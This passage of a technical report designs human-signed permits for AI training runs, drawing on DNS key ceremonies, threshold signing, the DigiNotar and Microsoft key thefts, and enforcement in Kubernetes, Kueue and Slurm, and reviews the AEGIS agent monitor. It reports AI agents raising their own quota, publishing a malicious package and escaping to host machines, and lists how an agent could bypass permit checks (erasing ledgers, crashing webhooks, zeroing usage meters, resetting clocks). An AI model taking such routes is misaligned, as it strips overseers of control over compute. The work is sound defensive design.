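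However, a run permit would be harder to check than the keys signed at a DNS ceremony. The people at the ceremony sign a short list of keys, and the keys' owner has a representative in the room. A training run involves large amounts of code and data, so the signers could more easily approve something they did not understand.

### What happened when people could not travel

Because of the pandemic, ICANN held its April 2020 ceremony in El Segundo with a small staff while key holders took part remotely. Some had mailed their deposit-box keys to ICANN beforehand. The HSM produced signatures covering nine months instead of three, so that nobody would have to gather again that year.

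This kept DNS running, but it weakened the control in two ways. Fewer independent people took part, and Verisign's keys were authorised three times as far ahead as usual. An organisation that used per-run permits would face similar pressure whenever its approvers were ill or travelling. It also couldn't make delays tolerable by signing permits in advance, because nobody can sign a permit for a run that researchers have not yet planned. Runs in progress could continue until their permits expired, but new ones would have to wait.

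Replacing the KSK took much longer. ICANN first replaced it in 2018 and planned a second change for 2021. According to a timeline published by NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group, key holders could not travel in 2020 or 2021, and in-person ceremonies resumed in 2022. ICANN generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because its HSMs were reaching the end of their life. ICANN finally adopted KSK-2024, which it generated on new HSMs.

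Resolvers, the systems that look up DNS names for users, then had to start trusting the new key. ICANN published it on 11 January 2025, signed with the old key. According to an ICANN blog post, resolvers that update automatically must detect a new key for 30 days before they trust it, and more than 95% of reporting resolvers had adopted this one. The wait makes it harder for someone who stole the old key to use it to introduce a key of their own, because the deception would have to go unnoticed for a month.

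ICANN switched to KSK-2024 on 11 October 2026. Four days later it announced that the change had gone as planned, although it was assessing reports that some systems had been affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. ICANN intends to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Shortly before the switch, Wessels and Arends, who work for Verisign and ICANN, called the process smooth and predictable in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, and the outcome largely supports that description.

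ICANN aims to change the key every three years, according to slides published by DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators and researchers. The first two changes were eight years apart. An AI developer could move faster because it would need to update only one cluster, rather than millions of other people's machines. But the delay began with travel and equipment problems, and a developer's ceremonies would also depend on travel and equipment.

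### Splitting a key among several people

ICANN's smart cards control access to a key that exists in one piece inside the HSM. Another approach is to split the key itself. The standard method is Shamir secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose three people each hold a share of a key, and any two of them should be able to recover it. The key in this example is 5, though a real key would be far larger. A dealer picks a random number, here 3, and forms the line *f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x* modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The three holders receive *f*(1) = 8, *f*(2) = 11 and *f*(3) = 14.

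Two points determine a line, so any two holders can find *f*(0), which is the key. Holders 1 and 3 calculate the slope as (14 − 8) / (3 − 1) = 3, then subtract it from the value at *x* = 1 to get *f*(0) = 8 − 3 = 5.

One holder alone learns nothing about the key. Holder 1 knows that the key plus the slope equals 8 modulo 17, but every key from 0 to 16 fits that equation with exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random. If the scheme used ordinary positive numbers without the modulus, holder 1 could tell that the key was less than 8. Real systems use a prime number dozens of digits long in place of 17. To require *k* people instead of two, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree *k* − 1.

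The holders must reassemble the key before they can sign with it, which puts the whole key on one machine, where malware could copy it. The thief could then sign anything without the holders. The dealer's machine has the same weakness when it creates the shares.

Threshold signing avoids this by having each holder compute part of the signature from their own share. It works well with Schnorr signatures, which have the form *s* = *r* + *c* × *key*, where *r* is a fresh random number and *c* is a public number calculated from the message and a public value derived from *r*. The formula uses only addition and multiplication, so the holders can split the calculation between them.

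Take holders 1 and 3 again. Their recovery calculation multiplies holder 1's share by 10 and holder 3's share by 8, then adds the results: 10 × 8 + 8 × 14 = 192, which is 5 modulo 17. Now suppose *c* is 4 and the holders pick random numbers 6 and 9.

- Holder 1 computes 6 + 4 × 10 × 8 = 326, which is 3 modulo 17.
- Holder 3 computes 9 + 4 × 8 × 14 = 457, which is 15 modulo 17.
- The parts add up to 18, which is 1 modulo 17.

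Someone with the whole key would have computed (6 + 9) + 4 × 5 = 35, which is also 1 modulo 17. The signature is the same, but neither holder's machine ever contained the key, 5. Each holder's random number hides their share from the other. Real protocols need extra safeguards against a dishonest holder who chooses a random number after seeing someone else's. The holders can also generate their shares jointly, so that no dealer is needed.

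An intruder would now have to compromise two machines to steal the key. This helps if the machines differ, but three identical laptops with the same software flaw offer little more protection than one. The holders' machines also have to exchange messages during signing, so if each is offline, people have to carry more data between them. Official standards are at an early stage. NIST published its *First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* in January 2026. For a developer starting now, an offline HSM with a quorum of cards is probably the easier choice, since ICANN has used one for years.

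### Moving data across the gap

An offline machine still has to receive a request and send back a signature, so some data must pass between it and the network. Someone can carry the request on a write-once disc or display it as a QR code for the offline machine's camera. A USB stick is more convenient but riskier, because it contains a small processor and people tend to reuse it. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, spread partly through USB sticks and damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems were not connected to the internet.

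Returning the signature to the cluster can be simpler. A signature in Ed25519, a widely used scheme, is only 64 bytes long, so the offline machine can display it as a QR code for a networked machine to scan. Nothing that has been plugged into the offline machine then needs to go back to the cluster.

The incoming request is the most exposed part, because an agent may have written it. A flaw in the program that reads the request could let a malicious file take over the offline laptop. The HSM should still keep the key from leaving, but the laptop could show the signers one request and send the HSM another. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the request short and rigidly formatted, so that a very simple program can read it. The request can identify code by its hash, so the code itself doesn't have to reach the offline machine.

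If engineers built the offline machine's software on a networked computer from public packages, an agent that tampered with those packages could have its code run at every ceremony without crossing any gap. This is a realistic worry, because Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package during one of the incidents described earlier. ICANN's check of the disc's hash confirms that the software is the intended version, but not that this version is sound. If several teams independently built the software from the same source code and compared the results, they would detect tampering on one team's build machine, but not a flaw in the shared source code.

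Outgoing data can leak the private key. Many signature schemes use a random number, and a corrupted signing device can choose that number so that an accomplice can later work out the key from published signatures. Ed25519 derives the number from the key and the message, so a correct device always produces the same signature for the same message. An organisation could give the same key to devices from two manufacturers, have both sign each permit, and investigate if the signatures differed.

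An offline machine can still be compromised, but an attacker has to plan ahead because there is no live connection through which to try one thing after another. The OpenAI agents in July made progress largely by trying things and seeing what happened.

### DigiNotar's vault

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had a hardware security module (HSM), smart cards, two-person approval and a very secure room. In 2011 an intruder still issued at least 531 false certificates in its name. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report of an investigation by the security company Fox-IT, explains how the protections failed.

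An employee had to pass several card-operated doors, a hand scanner and a PIN pad to reach DigiNotar's signing servers in person. Two people had to approve each ordinary certificate request. An employee then sent the request to a signing server, where software signed it automatically with a key in the HSM. Authorised staff had to activate that key first, with a smart card and a PIN.

But the HSM was reachable over DigiNotar's internal network. The intruder entered through public web servers on 17 June and tunnelled through other machines to reach the segment containing the signing servers on 1 July. The intruder first tried to create a false certificate the next day and first succeeded on 10 July. By the end, the intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed certificate authorities.

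Smart cards offered no protection once a key was active. DigiNotar could not say when its staff had used most of the cards. But logs showed that some servers were automatically signing lists of revoked certificates at regular intervals, which requires an active key. To keep this running, DigiNotar had to leave keys active, so the intruder could use them too.

The card for keys used in retail payments was an apparent exception, as it had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion. Hoogstraaten and colleagues point out that the intruder could not have issued certificates with an inactive key, even from a compromised server. This is about as close as the case comes to a direct comparison, and it favours keeping keys inactive, though it relies on DigiNotar's own account of the card.

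The two-person approval failed for a different reason. DigiNotar's staff recorded their approval in a database, but the signing software did not require proof of it, so someone who could send requests directly to the signing servers could skip the approval. The CAIS cluster has the same gap between staff review and what Slurm checks. Approval is much harder to skip if the signature itself requires the approvers to be present.

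DigiNotar noticed the false certificates on 19 July in a routine check and revoked those it could find. It missed one for Google's domains. Attackers used that certificate to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran, until DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September.

### The Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that American investigators link to the Chinese government, read email belonging to more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The group gained access by signing its own access tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but, as of March 2024, still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, according to the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online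 Intrusion* (2024).

Microsoft could not have kept this key in a safe, because its consumer services constantly needed it to sign new tokens. But the theft was only one of three failures. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but two years later its systems still accepted tokens signed with it. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts, yet Microsoft's business email service accepted its signatures.

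Offline issuance would fix neither of those other failures, since both were in how credentials were checked. A cluster that accepts any signature from any key its owner has ever trusted could start an unauthorised run even if the current issuing key never left its vault. Each machine has to check that the key has not expired and that the cluster's owner trusts it specifically to approve training runs.

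The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the forged tokens, using a custom alert on a log that was available only with a more expensive licence. A compromised signing key makes attacks harder to detect because the forged tokens look legitimate, as Ryan Galluzzo of NIST explains in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*.

Offline permits would make forgeries easier to spot because there would be few permits to check. If people signed eleven permits in a month and the cluster accepted twelve, comparing the cluster's log with the paper record of the signing ceremonies would reveal the discrepancy. An agent with control of the cluster might alter the log, as the intruder at DigiNotar altered records, so the count of accepted permits would have to come from a system the agent didn't control.

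### The case for short-lived credentials

Many security engineers would object that all this runs against current best practice, which is to issue credentials automatically and let them expire quickly. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST report published in draft as IR 8587, supports this objection by recommending that access tokens last no more than an hour. The report is aimed at federal agencies and their cloud providers, and the three agencies' practices of October 2026 refer to it on identity tokens.

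The draft also sets maximum periods for using a signing key:

| Where the key is used | Recommended maximum |
|---|---|
| A cloud service, with the key shared by several customers | 30 days |
| A cloud service, with a separate key for each customer | 3 months |
| An organisation's own premises | 1 year |

Short lifetimes limit the value of stolen credentials, and automation makes short lifetimes practical. The draft recommends replacing keys automatically, partly because people make mistakes. Microsoft's experience supports this. It replaced its consumer signing keys by hand, but stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process contributed to a major cloud outage, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures in Government Email*. As a result, the stolen key stayed in service. An offline ceremony is also a manual process that people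 may postpone or abandon, and even a careful organisation can fall behind, as ICANN's five-year delay shows.

These are good reasons to use short-lived credentials for everyday access. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential can be used, but it does very little to restrict an agent that can request another. An agent that renews an hourly token 720 times has had access for 30 days.

An organisation can have both. People sign a permit offline that sets the limits of a run, and an online issuer supplies hourly tokens within those limits. If *P* is the permit and *T* is the token, a machine runs the job only if all of these conditions hold:

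- Verify(*pk*<sub>offline</sub>, *P*, σ<sub>*P*</sub>) returns yes.
- Verify(*pk*<sub>online</sub>, *T*, σ<sub>*T*</sub>) returns yes.
- Everything that *T* allows is within what *P* allows.
- Both *P* and *T* are in date.

An agent that takes over the online issuer can create any token, but it still can't do more than the permit allows. Copying the permit alone doesn't help it either, because it still needs a token. The permit only limits the agent if the machines check it themselves. If they check only the token and rely on the issuer to check the permit, the arrangement has the same flaw as DigiNotar's approval database.

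The draft's other recommendations suit this design. It calls for signing keys that work only in one defined part of a system, which would have prevented the Microsoft key from giving access to business email. It requires HSMs for the most sensitive federal systems. It also advises that two or more people control any manual handling of keys, especially long-lived or valuable ones. But the HSM requirement alone would not have protected DigiNotar, which had four. The draft is mainly about services that sign tokens continuously, so it is less useful for a key that people use a few times a month.

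### Expiry and revocation

Organisations can withdraw a credential by letting it expire or by revoking it early. Expiry is more reliable because each machine can apply it without receiving a message. Revocation depends on a message, which an agent that controls the network may be able to block. Even without an attacker, organisations cannot always revoke a credential everywhere immediately when machines check signatures without consulting a central record, as Galluzzo and Regenscheid acknowledge.

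Suppose staff discover on day 3 that the 30-day run is doing something they did not approve. If they still control the online issuer, they can stop renewing the job's tokens, and the job will end within an hour, as long as the machines stop jobs whose tokens have expired. If an agent controls the issuer, it can keep renewing the tokens until the permit expires 27 days later. Ten-day permits would reduce that to seven days. Shorter permits would not necessarily require more ceremonies, because people could sign all three permits in one ceremony and keep the later two in a safe until they were needed.

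Expiry also depends on the machines' clocks being correct. An agent that could set them back could make an expired permit valid again, so the time has to come from a source the agent cannot change.

Stopping a run should take less authority than starting one. If three key holders had to meet to revoke a permit, the control would slow down people who needed to act quickly. A single operator on duty could have the power to revoke permits. An agent that captured that power could disrupt research by stopping approved runs, but could not use it to start new ones.

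DigiNotar's case also shows that a list of revoked credentials can be incomplete. The company could list only the certificates it knew about, and the intruder had tampered with the records. On 1 September 2011, its revocation service began treating every certificate missing from the official records as revoked, which blocked false certificates that nobody had found. A cluster could likewise accept only permits on a list that people had signed offline. With a few large runs a month, the list would be short enough to check by hand.

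If the issuing key is stolen, revoking individual permits doesn't help because the thief can sign more, so people have to replace the public key on every machine. They could prepare by generating a spare key at the first ceremony, storing its private half at another site, and installing its public half on the machines in advance, marked as inactive. The machines should require a signature made with the spare's private key before activating the spare, so that a thief who has only the current key cannot interfere with the change. People should then destroy the old private key and every backup of it, because a machine restored from an old copy may still accept permits signed with that key.

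## What would a signed permit for a training run say, and how would a cluster enforce it?

No organisation appears to issue permits for training runs, so this design is an illustration. However, schedulers already do much of what it needs. The closest precedent is Flux, a scheduler developed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

When someone submits a job to a shared Flux system, client software signs a message for them. The message contains the full job description, a unique number, a time stamp and lifetime, the intended recipient, and the resources the job may use. A small program on each machine verifies the signature, recipient and lifetime before it launches the job. This program is the only part of Flux that runs with administrator rights, and multi-user production systems must use it.

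This falls well short of human approval. The user signs alone, so an agent with the user's account can sign too. The same request can also run more than once, because Flux logs repeats but accepts them until the request expires. An example configuration from Flux allows a lifetime of two weeks. The page with that example recommends verifying signatures with MUNGE, whose shared key would let any machine that holds it forge a request.

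A run permit would keep the signed description and the check on each machine, but several approvers would sign it instead of the user. It would also add a budget.

### What the permit contains

Suppose the researcher asks for the first ten days of the 30-day run, on 4,096 accelerators. The permit might look like this:

| Field | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permit number | 0147 | The cluster can refuse a number that another run has used |
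| Cluster | Its name and a list of 512 machines | A copy of the permit doesn't work anywhere else |
| Code digest | Hash of the container image | Nobody can swap the code after approval |
| Configuration digest | Hash of the full job description and settings | The same code can do very different things with different settings |
| Data and starting weights | Hashes of two file lists | Approval to train a small model doesn't extend to a stronger one |
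| Maximum accelerators | 4,096 | The run can't spread over the rest of the cluster |
| Total accelerator-hours | 983,040 | Repeated jobs can't add up to a longer run |
| Network rights | The run's own machines and storage only | The job can't fetch new code or send weights out |
| Start and end | 00:00 UTC on 1 March to 00:00 UTC on 11 March | A stolen or forgotten permit soon stops working |
| Signatures | Three of five approvers | One dishonest or deceived person isn't enough |

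The configuration digest (hash) has to cover everything that determines what the machines will execute. In Kubernetes, for example, a job description can override the command built into a container image, so an approved image that contains a general-purpose language such as Python could run a different script. Flux avoids this by signing the executables, arguments, working directory and environment variables together.

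Hashing the starting weights need not delay the run much, even if they are very large. One machine hashing a gigabyte per second would take over half an hour to hash a two-terabyte checkpoint. If the run's 512 machines split the work, each could hash its share of about four gigabytes in four seconds and check the result against a list of expected hashes. The permit would then only have to include the hash of that list.

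The budget is useful because approvers would probably give the run more than ten days to use its ten days of computing, in case it has to wait in a queue. In ten days, 4,096 accelerators can use at most 983,040 accelerator-hours. If the permit lasted 14 days and had no budget, the run could use 1,376,256.

### The admission check

Let *P* be the permit, *a* the number of accelerators the job requests, and *t* the job's time limit in hours. The cluster keeps a ledger of every permit number it has accepted and the hours left on each.

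1. Verify the signatures on *P* with the approvers' public keys. Refuse the job unless at least three different approvers have signed.
2. Refuse the job if *P* names another cluster, if the date is outside the permitted period, or if the ledger shows that the permit number has been used.
3. Compute the digests of the code, configuration, data list and starting weights. Refuse the job if any of them differs from *P*.
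4. Refuse the job if *a* is above the maximum or if *a* × *t* is more than the hours left. Otherwise, record the permit number and reserve *a* × *t* hours in the ledger.
5. Issue a workload identity that contains the permit number and lasts for one hour.
6. Start the job with only the network access that *P* allows.
7. Every minute, add the accelerator time used since the last reading to the total. Renew the workload identity each hour while the job is within its limits.
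8. Stop the job when it reaches the budget, when the permit ends or when the workload identity expires. Return any unused hours to the ledger.

Small mistakes in the software that checks permits would seriously weaken these controls. If the software counted signatures instead of signers, one approver could sign three times. If it took the approvers' public keys from the permit itself, an agent could write a permit that listed its own keys. If the ledger checked a permit's number and recorded it in separate operations, an agent could submit two copies at once and have both accepted. Databases prevent this by combining the two operations into one transaction.

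The approvers could use threshold signing instead, in which case the cluster would verify a single signature and have nothing to count.

### Where the checks go in Kubernetes

During admission, the Kubernetes API server can pass a request to a webhook, a separate program that accepts or rejects it, as Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* explains. A webhook could verify the permit's signatures and dates, and compare its digests with those in the job description. A cluster owner can set Kubernetes to block or allow requests when a webhook doesn't respond. Kubernetes has to block them when the permit webhook doesn't respond, or an agent could start a run without a valid permit by crashing the webhook.

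The budget fits better in Kueue, a Kubernetes add-on that manages queues and quotas for large jobs. AI developers already use it, including Runway, which makes video-generating models and chose Kueue to manage quotas and admission on its research GPUs. Kueue reserves quota for a job, then admits it once every admission check on the queue has passed, according to Kueue's *Admission*. Owners can write their own checks and limit a check to certain types of hardware, so a permit check could apply only to the large accelerators.

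Kueue's *Admission Check* describes several behaviours that suit a permit. If the check is missing or the program behind it isn't active, Kueue makes the whole queue inactive, so a broken check doesn't let jobs through. If a running job's check later changes to "Retry" or "Rejected", Kueue evicts the job and releases its quota, so people could stop a run by withholding a renewal. But adding a new check to a queue doesn't evict jobs that Kueue has already admitted, so an owner who introduced permits would have to deal with those jobs separately.

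Kueue reserves a job's quota before the check finishes, and other jobs can't use that quota in the meantime. If the check had to wait for three approvers to reach a safe, 4,096 accelerators could stand idle. The researcher should therefore get the permit before submitting the job. If there isn't one, the check should return "Retry", which releases the quota.

### Where the checks go in Slurm

In Slurm, the check belongs in a job submit plugin. According to SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API*, the central controller runs the plugin on each job request, whichever command the user submits it with. The controller calls a second function in the plugin when someone modifies a job, so an agent couldn't submit a small job and then enlarge it without another check.

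The plugin has to be quick. If it uses Slurm's scripting interface, the controller can run only one copy of the script at a time and holds internal locks while the script runs, so a slow check blocks most of the controller's other work. Verifying a few signatures takes a few milliseconds at most, but hashing two terabytes in the controller would halt the cluster. The plugin should therefore only compare the digests in the request with those in the permit. Each machine can then hash the actual files in a prolog, a script that Slurm runs on a machine before a job starts there.

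The machines would have to do this even if the controller had time, because on many Slurm clusters the training code is in a shared folder, where the researcher or an agent can edit it between submission and launch.

Slurm can also run checks inside its user-side commands, but an agent could bypass them. SchedMD's *cli filter* warns that sites cannot rely on these checks for security. Slurm's *cli filter.lua.example* explains that users can avoid them by using another configuration file or building their own version of the tools.

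### Keeping the check out of the job owner's reach

In Apollo Research's test, the o3 model could raise its own quota because it could edit the file that set the quota. A permit check has the same weakness if the job's owner, or an agent using the owner's account, can write to anything the check depends on.

Kueue stores the result of each admission check in a status field on the job's record. Anyone with permission to edit that field could mark the permit check as passed without having a permit. This would repeat DigiNotar's mistake of recording approval in a database that the signing software never verified. Slurm's usage meter has a similar weakness. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* describes a usage factor that multiplies the time counted for a job, and a factor of zero means the job adds no usage. An agent that could change this setting could train without the meter counting its usage.

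Cluster owners normally create admission policies through the API, so an agent with administrator rights over the API can delete them. Kubernetes 1.36 partly fixed this by letting the API server load policies from files on its own disk, which nobody can remove through the API (Kubernetes, 2026). These policies take effect before the server accepts its first request, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*. An agent that gains administrator rights on the server's machine can still edit the files, and agents in the July incident did get from a cluster to the underlying machine.

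The feature is also in alpha and off by default in Kubernetes 1.36, according to *Manifest-Based Admission Control*. Kubernetes says policies loaded this way can't read settings from other objects in the cluster, so they couldn't look up a permit number in a ledger stored there. A webhook loaded from disk could consult a ledger elsewhere, but the webhook itself has to be at a fixed web address.

That restriction is a reason to run the ledger, the meter and the issuer of workload identities on a few dedicated machines, which would be sensible anyway. These machines would accept no user jobs, process only short messages in a fixed format, and have no accounts for researchers or their agents. The meter would count the accelerators that the scheduler has assigned, not the usage that the job reports.

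A cautious designer would still assume that an agent can take over those machines. It could then erase the ledger and start permit 0147 twice, once on each half of the cluster. Each of the 1,024 machines can verify the permit, but it can't detect how many others are running under the same permit. The example permit therefore lists 512 machines by name. A machine that isn't on the list refuses the job, so the limit of 4,096 accelerators holds even if the ledger is wrong. The limit then depends on the software that launches jobs on each machine, and an agent that replaced that software could ignore the permit.

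### What existing security tools already supply

Several widely used tools cover parts of this design. SPIFFE is a standard for workload identities. Its main implementation, SPIRE, verifies properties of a running program and then gives it a short-lived identity, which is most of what step 5 needs. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE as ready for production use but note that it handles only identity, not authorisation. Another program has to decide whether the job with that identity may use 4,096 accelerators.

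Signed images help with step 3. Sigstore, an open-source project, lets a developer or a build system sign software without keeping a long-lived key. The signer proves its identity through an ordinary login service, receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, signs the image, and records the signature in a public log. A cluster can then check who signed the image and whether anyone has changed it since.

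Build provenance records how an image was made, which a signature on the image doesn't show. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework in which a build system issues a signed statement of the source code and build process behind a piece of software. At its higher build levels, the people who wrote the code can't easily forge this statement. The statement would help approvers, who would otherwise see only a hash, connect the image to reviewed source code.

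A policy engine such as Kyverno can reject jobs at admission if they break an owner's rules, including rules on labels and resource limits, according to Kyverno's *Kubernetes Admission Controllers*. With such rules, a cluster could already require every large job to use a signed image with good provenance and to run under a recognised identity.

An agent with a researcher's account might meet all of those requirements by committing some code, waiting for the build system to build and sign it, and submitting the job. Every statement about the job would be true, but no person would have decided to use a million accelerator-hours on it. These tools also run without people, so they can issue a practically unlimited number of credentials.

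Just-in-time provisioning comes closer to a permit. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) defines it as granting access when a task needs it and revoking it automatically when the task ends, and recommends the practice as a way to eliminate standing privileges. The definition covers only when access begins and ends, so software may grant it. If an agent can request access and an online service grants it, that access is part of *A*\*, everything the agent holds or can obtain. A run permit also ends automatically, but it requires signatures that only people can supply, and each set of signatures authorizes a fixed amount of computing.

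### A ten-day run, released one day at a time

The example run uses 4,096 × 24 = 98,304 accelerator-hours a day, or 983,040 in ten days. If the permit released the whole budget on the first morning, people who became worried on the third day could only send an order to stop. If an agent blocked that order, the run could still use the 786,432 accelerator-hours left after the first two days.

Daily release avoids this dependence on a message getting through. The permit describes the whole run, but the run can't continue past midnight unless people authorise it again. If they withhold the next authorisation, the run can use at most 98,304 more accelerator-hours, or 24,576 if they decide at six in the evening.

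As with shorter permits, the approvers could sign all ten authorisations in one ceremony and keep them in a safe. Another method needs only one signature and uses an idea that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport published in 1981 for passwords. At the ceremony, the offline machine picks a long random number *r*<sub>10</sub> and hashes it repeatedly:

*r*<sub>9</sub> = *H*(*r*<sub>10</sub>), *r*<sub>8</sub> = *H*(*r*<sub>9</sub>), and so on down to *r*<sub>0</sub> = *H*(*r*<sub>1</sub>).

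The signed permit contains *r*<sub>0</sub>. The offline machine prints the other ten values on separate sheets, and people seal each sheet in an envelope. On day 1, someone opens the first envelope and scans *r*<sub>1</sub> into the cluster. Each of the 512 machines hashes it and confirms that the result is *r*<sub>0</sub>. On day 2, the machines receive *r*<sub>2</sub> and confirm that its hash is *r*<sub>1</sub>.

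An agent that has seen *r*<sub>1</sub> can't work out *r*<sub>2</sub>, because nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards. But anyone who reads the sheet for day 10 can easily calculate the values for every earlier day by running the function forwards, so the last envelope needs the most protection.

If all ten values were delivered at the start, people could no longer stop the run by doing nothing. The machines would still check the dates, but they would already have each day's value, so people would have to send a stop order, which might not arrive. A server that stored the envelopes' contents and released one value each midnight would have the same flaw. Scanning three values on a Friday to avoid coming in at the weekend would also have this flaw, although the possible loss would be smaller, at 294,912 accelerator-hours.

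Someone also has to scan the next value on time. Scanning it an hour early briefly gives the run up to 25 hours of authority, or 102,400 accelerator-hours, while scanning it an hour late stops the run and leaves the accelerators idle for that hour. The operator could have the job save a checkpoint shortly before midnight, so that a late scan delays the run without losing completed work.

Kueue could handle the daily stop through its admission check. At midnight, the program behind the check would set the job's state to "Retry" unless it had received the new value. Kueue would then evict the job and put it back in the queue. "Rejected" would be a poor choice for a delay, because someone has to reactivate a rejected job by hand.

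In Slurm the obvious tool is a limit called GrpTRESMins, which caps the total resource-minutes that a group of jobs may use. One day of the example run is 5,898,240 accelerator-minutes. SchedMD's documentation says that Slurm kills the group's running jobs when they reach the limit, so an operator could raise it by that amount each morning. There are several traps, however:

- Slurm gradually forgets past usage unless the owner turns this off. With a half-life of seven days, a group that had used its whole budget would get half of it back after a week.
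- In "safe" mode, Slurm starts a job only if the remaining budget covers its full time limit, but then never kills it for exceeding a budget, even if someone lowers the limit.
- A limit on one named type of GPU doesn't apply to a job that asks for GPUs without naming a type.

The live meter may also be less reliable than the documentation implies. In the April 2023 slurm-users thread *Terminating Jobs based on GrpTRESMins*, a user reported that recorded usage changed only when a job ended, so running jobs continued past the limit. Another member thought this was how Slurm worked. Two posts aren't conclusive, and later versions may behave differently, so anyone relying on the limit would need to test it.

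It would be safer to split the run into ten one-day jobs, each starting from the last checkpoint. "Safe" mode then becomes useful, because each job ends at its own time limit and the next can't start until someone has added that day's budget. This method doesn't need Slurm to measure usage correctly in the middle of a job.

### Restarts, failed machines and new settings

An admission check that required exact digests and single-use numbers would stop most large runs within a day or so. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs in 2024. At the same rate per GPU, the example run would have about 19 interruptions in ten days. Nobody could gather three approvers for each one, so the permit has to cover ordinary restarts in advance.

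The permit number should therefore cover one run, which may consist of several jobs. When a job fails, the ledger would allow another to start under the same number if the first had ended, and would count its usage against the same budget. If the run saves a checkpoint every hour, each interruption loses half an hour's work on average, or 2,048 accelerator-hours. Nineteen interruptions would waste 38,912 accelerator-hours, about 4% of the total, and approvers might reasonably allow for that when they set the budget and the end date.

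The starting weights are harder to specify because a restart loads a checkpoint that didn't exist when people signed the permit, so the permit can't contain its digest. On a restart, the cluster could instead accept either the original weights or any checkpoint the same run had saved. To recognize those checkpoints, it would need a storage service outside the job's control to record each one's digest and the permit number as the job saved it. An agent that took over the storage service could substitute another model's weights, but it would still have to train them with the approved code and within the remaining budget.

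The permit lists machines by name, so the approvers could include spares to replace machines that fail. If the list had 530 machines, 18 could fail before the run shrank. The scheduler would normally enforce the limit of 4,096 accelerators, but an agent that controlled the scheduler could use all 530 machines at once, giving it 4,240 accelerators, or 3.5% more than people had approved. That excess seems acceptable in exchange for avoiding emergency ceremonies.

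Researchers also adjust runs during training. They might lower the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, after the model's performance suddenly worsens. If the permit held a single digest of the whole configuration, the changed configuration would no longer match it. The permit could instead hold a digest of the settings that must stay fixed and list permitted ranges for a few others, such as a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.0003. The check would refuse any value outside its range.

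Approvers should allow ranges only for settings that can't turn the run into a different project. The fixed part should include the data sources, the code that scores a model's answers in reinforcement learning, the tools the model can use during training, and where the run stores its weights. An agent that could change the scoring code could train a model for almost any behaviour without changing the rest of the configuration.

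A bug in the training code is the hardest case, because fixing it changes the code digest. The strict solution is a replacement permit that lists the old permit's number, closes that permit and carries over only its unused hours. If the cluster left the old permit open, the researcher would have two allotments of hours. But a replacement requires another signing ceremony, so a serious bug found on a Sunday night could leave 4,096 accelerators idle until the ceremony takes place.

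The approvers could avoid that delay by accepting provenance in place of an exact digest. The permit might allow any image that a particular build system made from a particular repository, provided two named people reviewed the change. A fix could then reach the cluster in an hour. But the reviewers would be approving code on a networked website, and an agent that took over their accounts could approve its own changes. The offline approvers would still set the budget, but they would no longer control the code. For a run in which agents write much of the code, that is a large concession, and the delay is probably worth accepting.

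### Monitoring what a job does after it starts

A permit fixes a job's code and size, but a job that complies with it may still misbehave, especially if it contains an AI agent that reads untrusted data. To address this on Slurm clusters, *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes AEGIS, a system that monitors authorised agents and stops those that break their limits.

AEGIS attests to how an agent behaves, whereas attestation usually means signed evidence from hardware about a device and the software it has loaded. Each agent receives a signed profile, tied to its Slurm job number, that lists the files, network addresses, tools and resources it may use. A small program inside each machine's operating system records the agent's file access, network connections and commands. Every second, a collector on the machine sends a signed report to a central verifier, which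 compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

Li and colleagues tested four attacks using hijacked agents. In three, they hid instructions in a shared data file, a temporary folder on a shared machine, or the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, hijacked agents worked together to smuggle data out through shared storage. They ran the real software on a single 256-core machine, three times for each attack, and it detected the attack every time. Detection typically took half a second, mostly because the test started each attack halfway between two of the one-second reports.

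They also replayed recorded attacks through a simulation to compare AEGIS with simpler defences:

| Defence | Attacks detected, out of four |
|---|---|
| AEGIS with every mechanism on | 4 |
| AEGIS without any one of its four specialised mechanisms | 3 |
| Network data-loss prevention | 2 |
| File access auditing | 2 |
| Strict sandboxing | 2 |
| Behaviour analysis of each agent separately | 0 |

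These results are promising for a prototype, but the tests were small and the developers designed both the attacks and the defence. Each specialised mechanism matches one attack, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the defence would stop an attack the developers didn't anticipate. One of the four mechanisms, which looks for known patterns of malicious instructions, is off by default.

AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows, one of them a machine learning pipeline. But the workflows contained only 42 actions, so even if these were a random sample of real work, the result would be consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 7% per action. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't rule out false alarms.

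The overhead looks modest. The verifier used about 0.04% of the machine's processing time with reports at one-second intervals. Recording slowed file reading by 28% in a worst-case test that only read files. In simulations with up to 500 agents, the overhead was usually below 5%, but nobody has yet run the system on a cluster of many machines.

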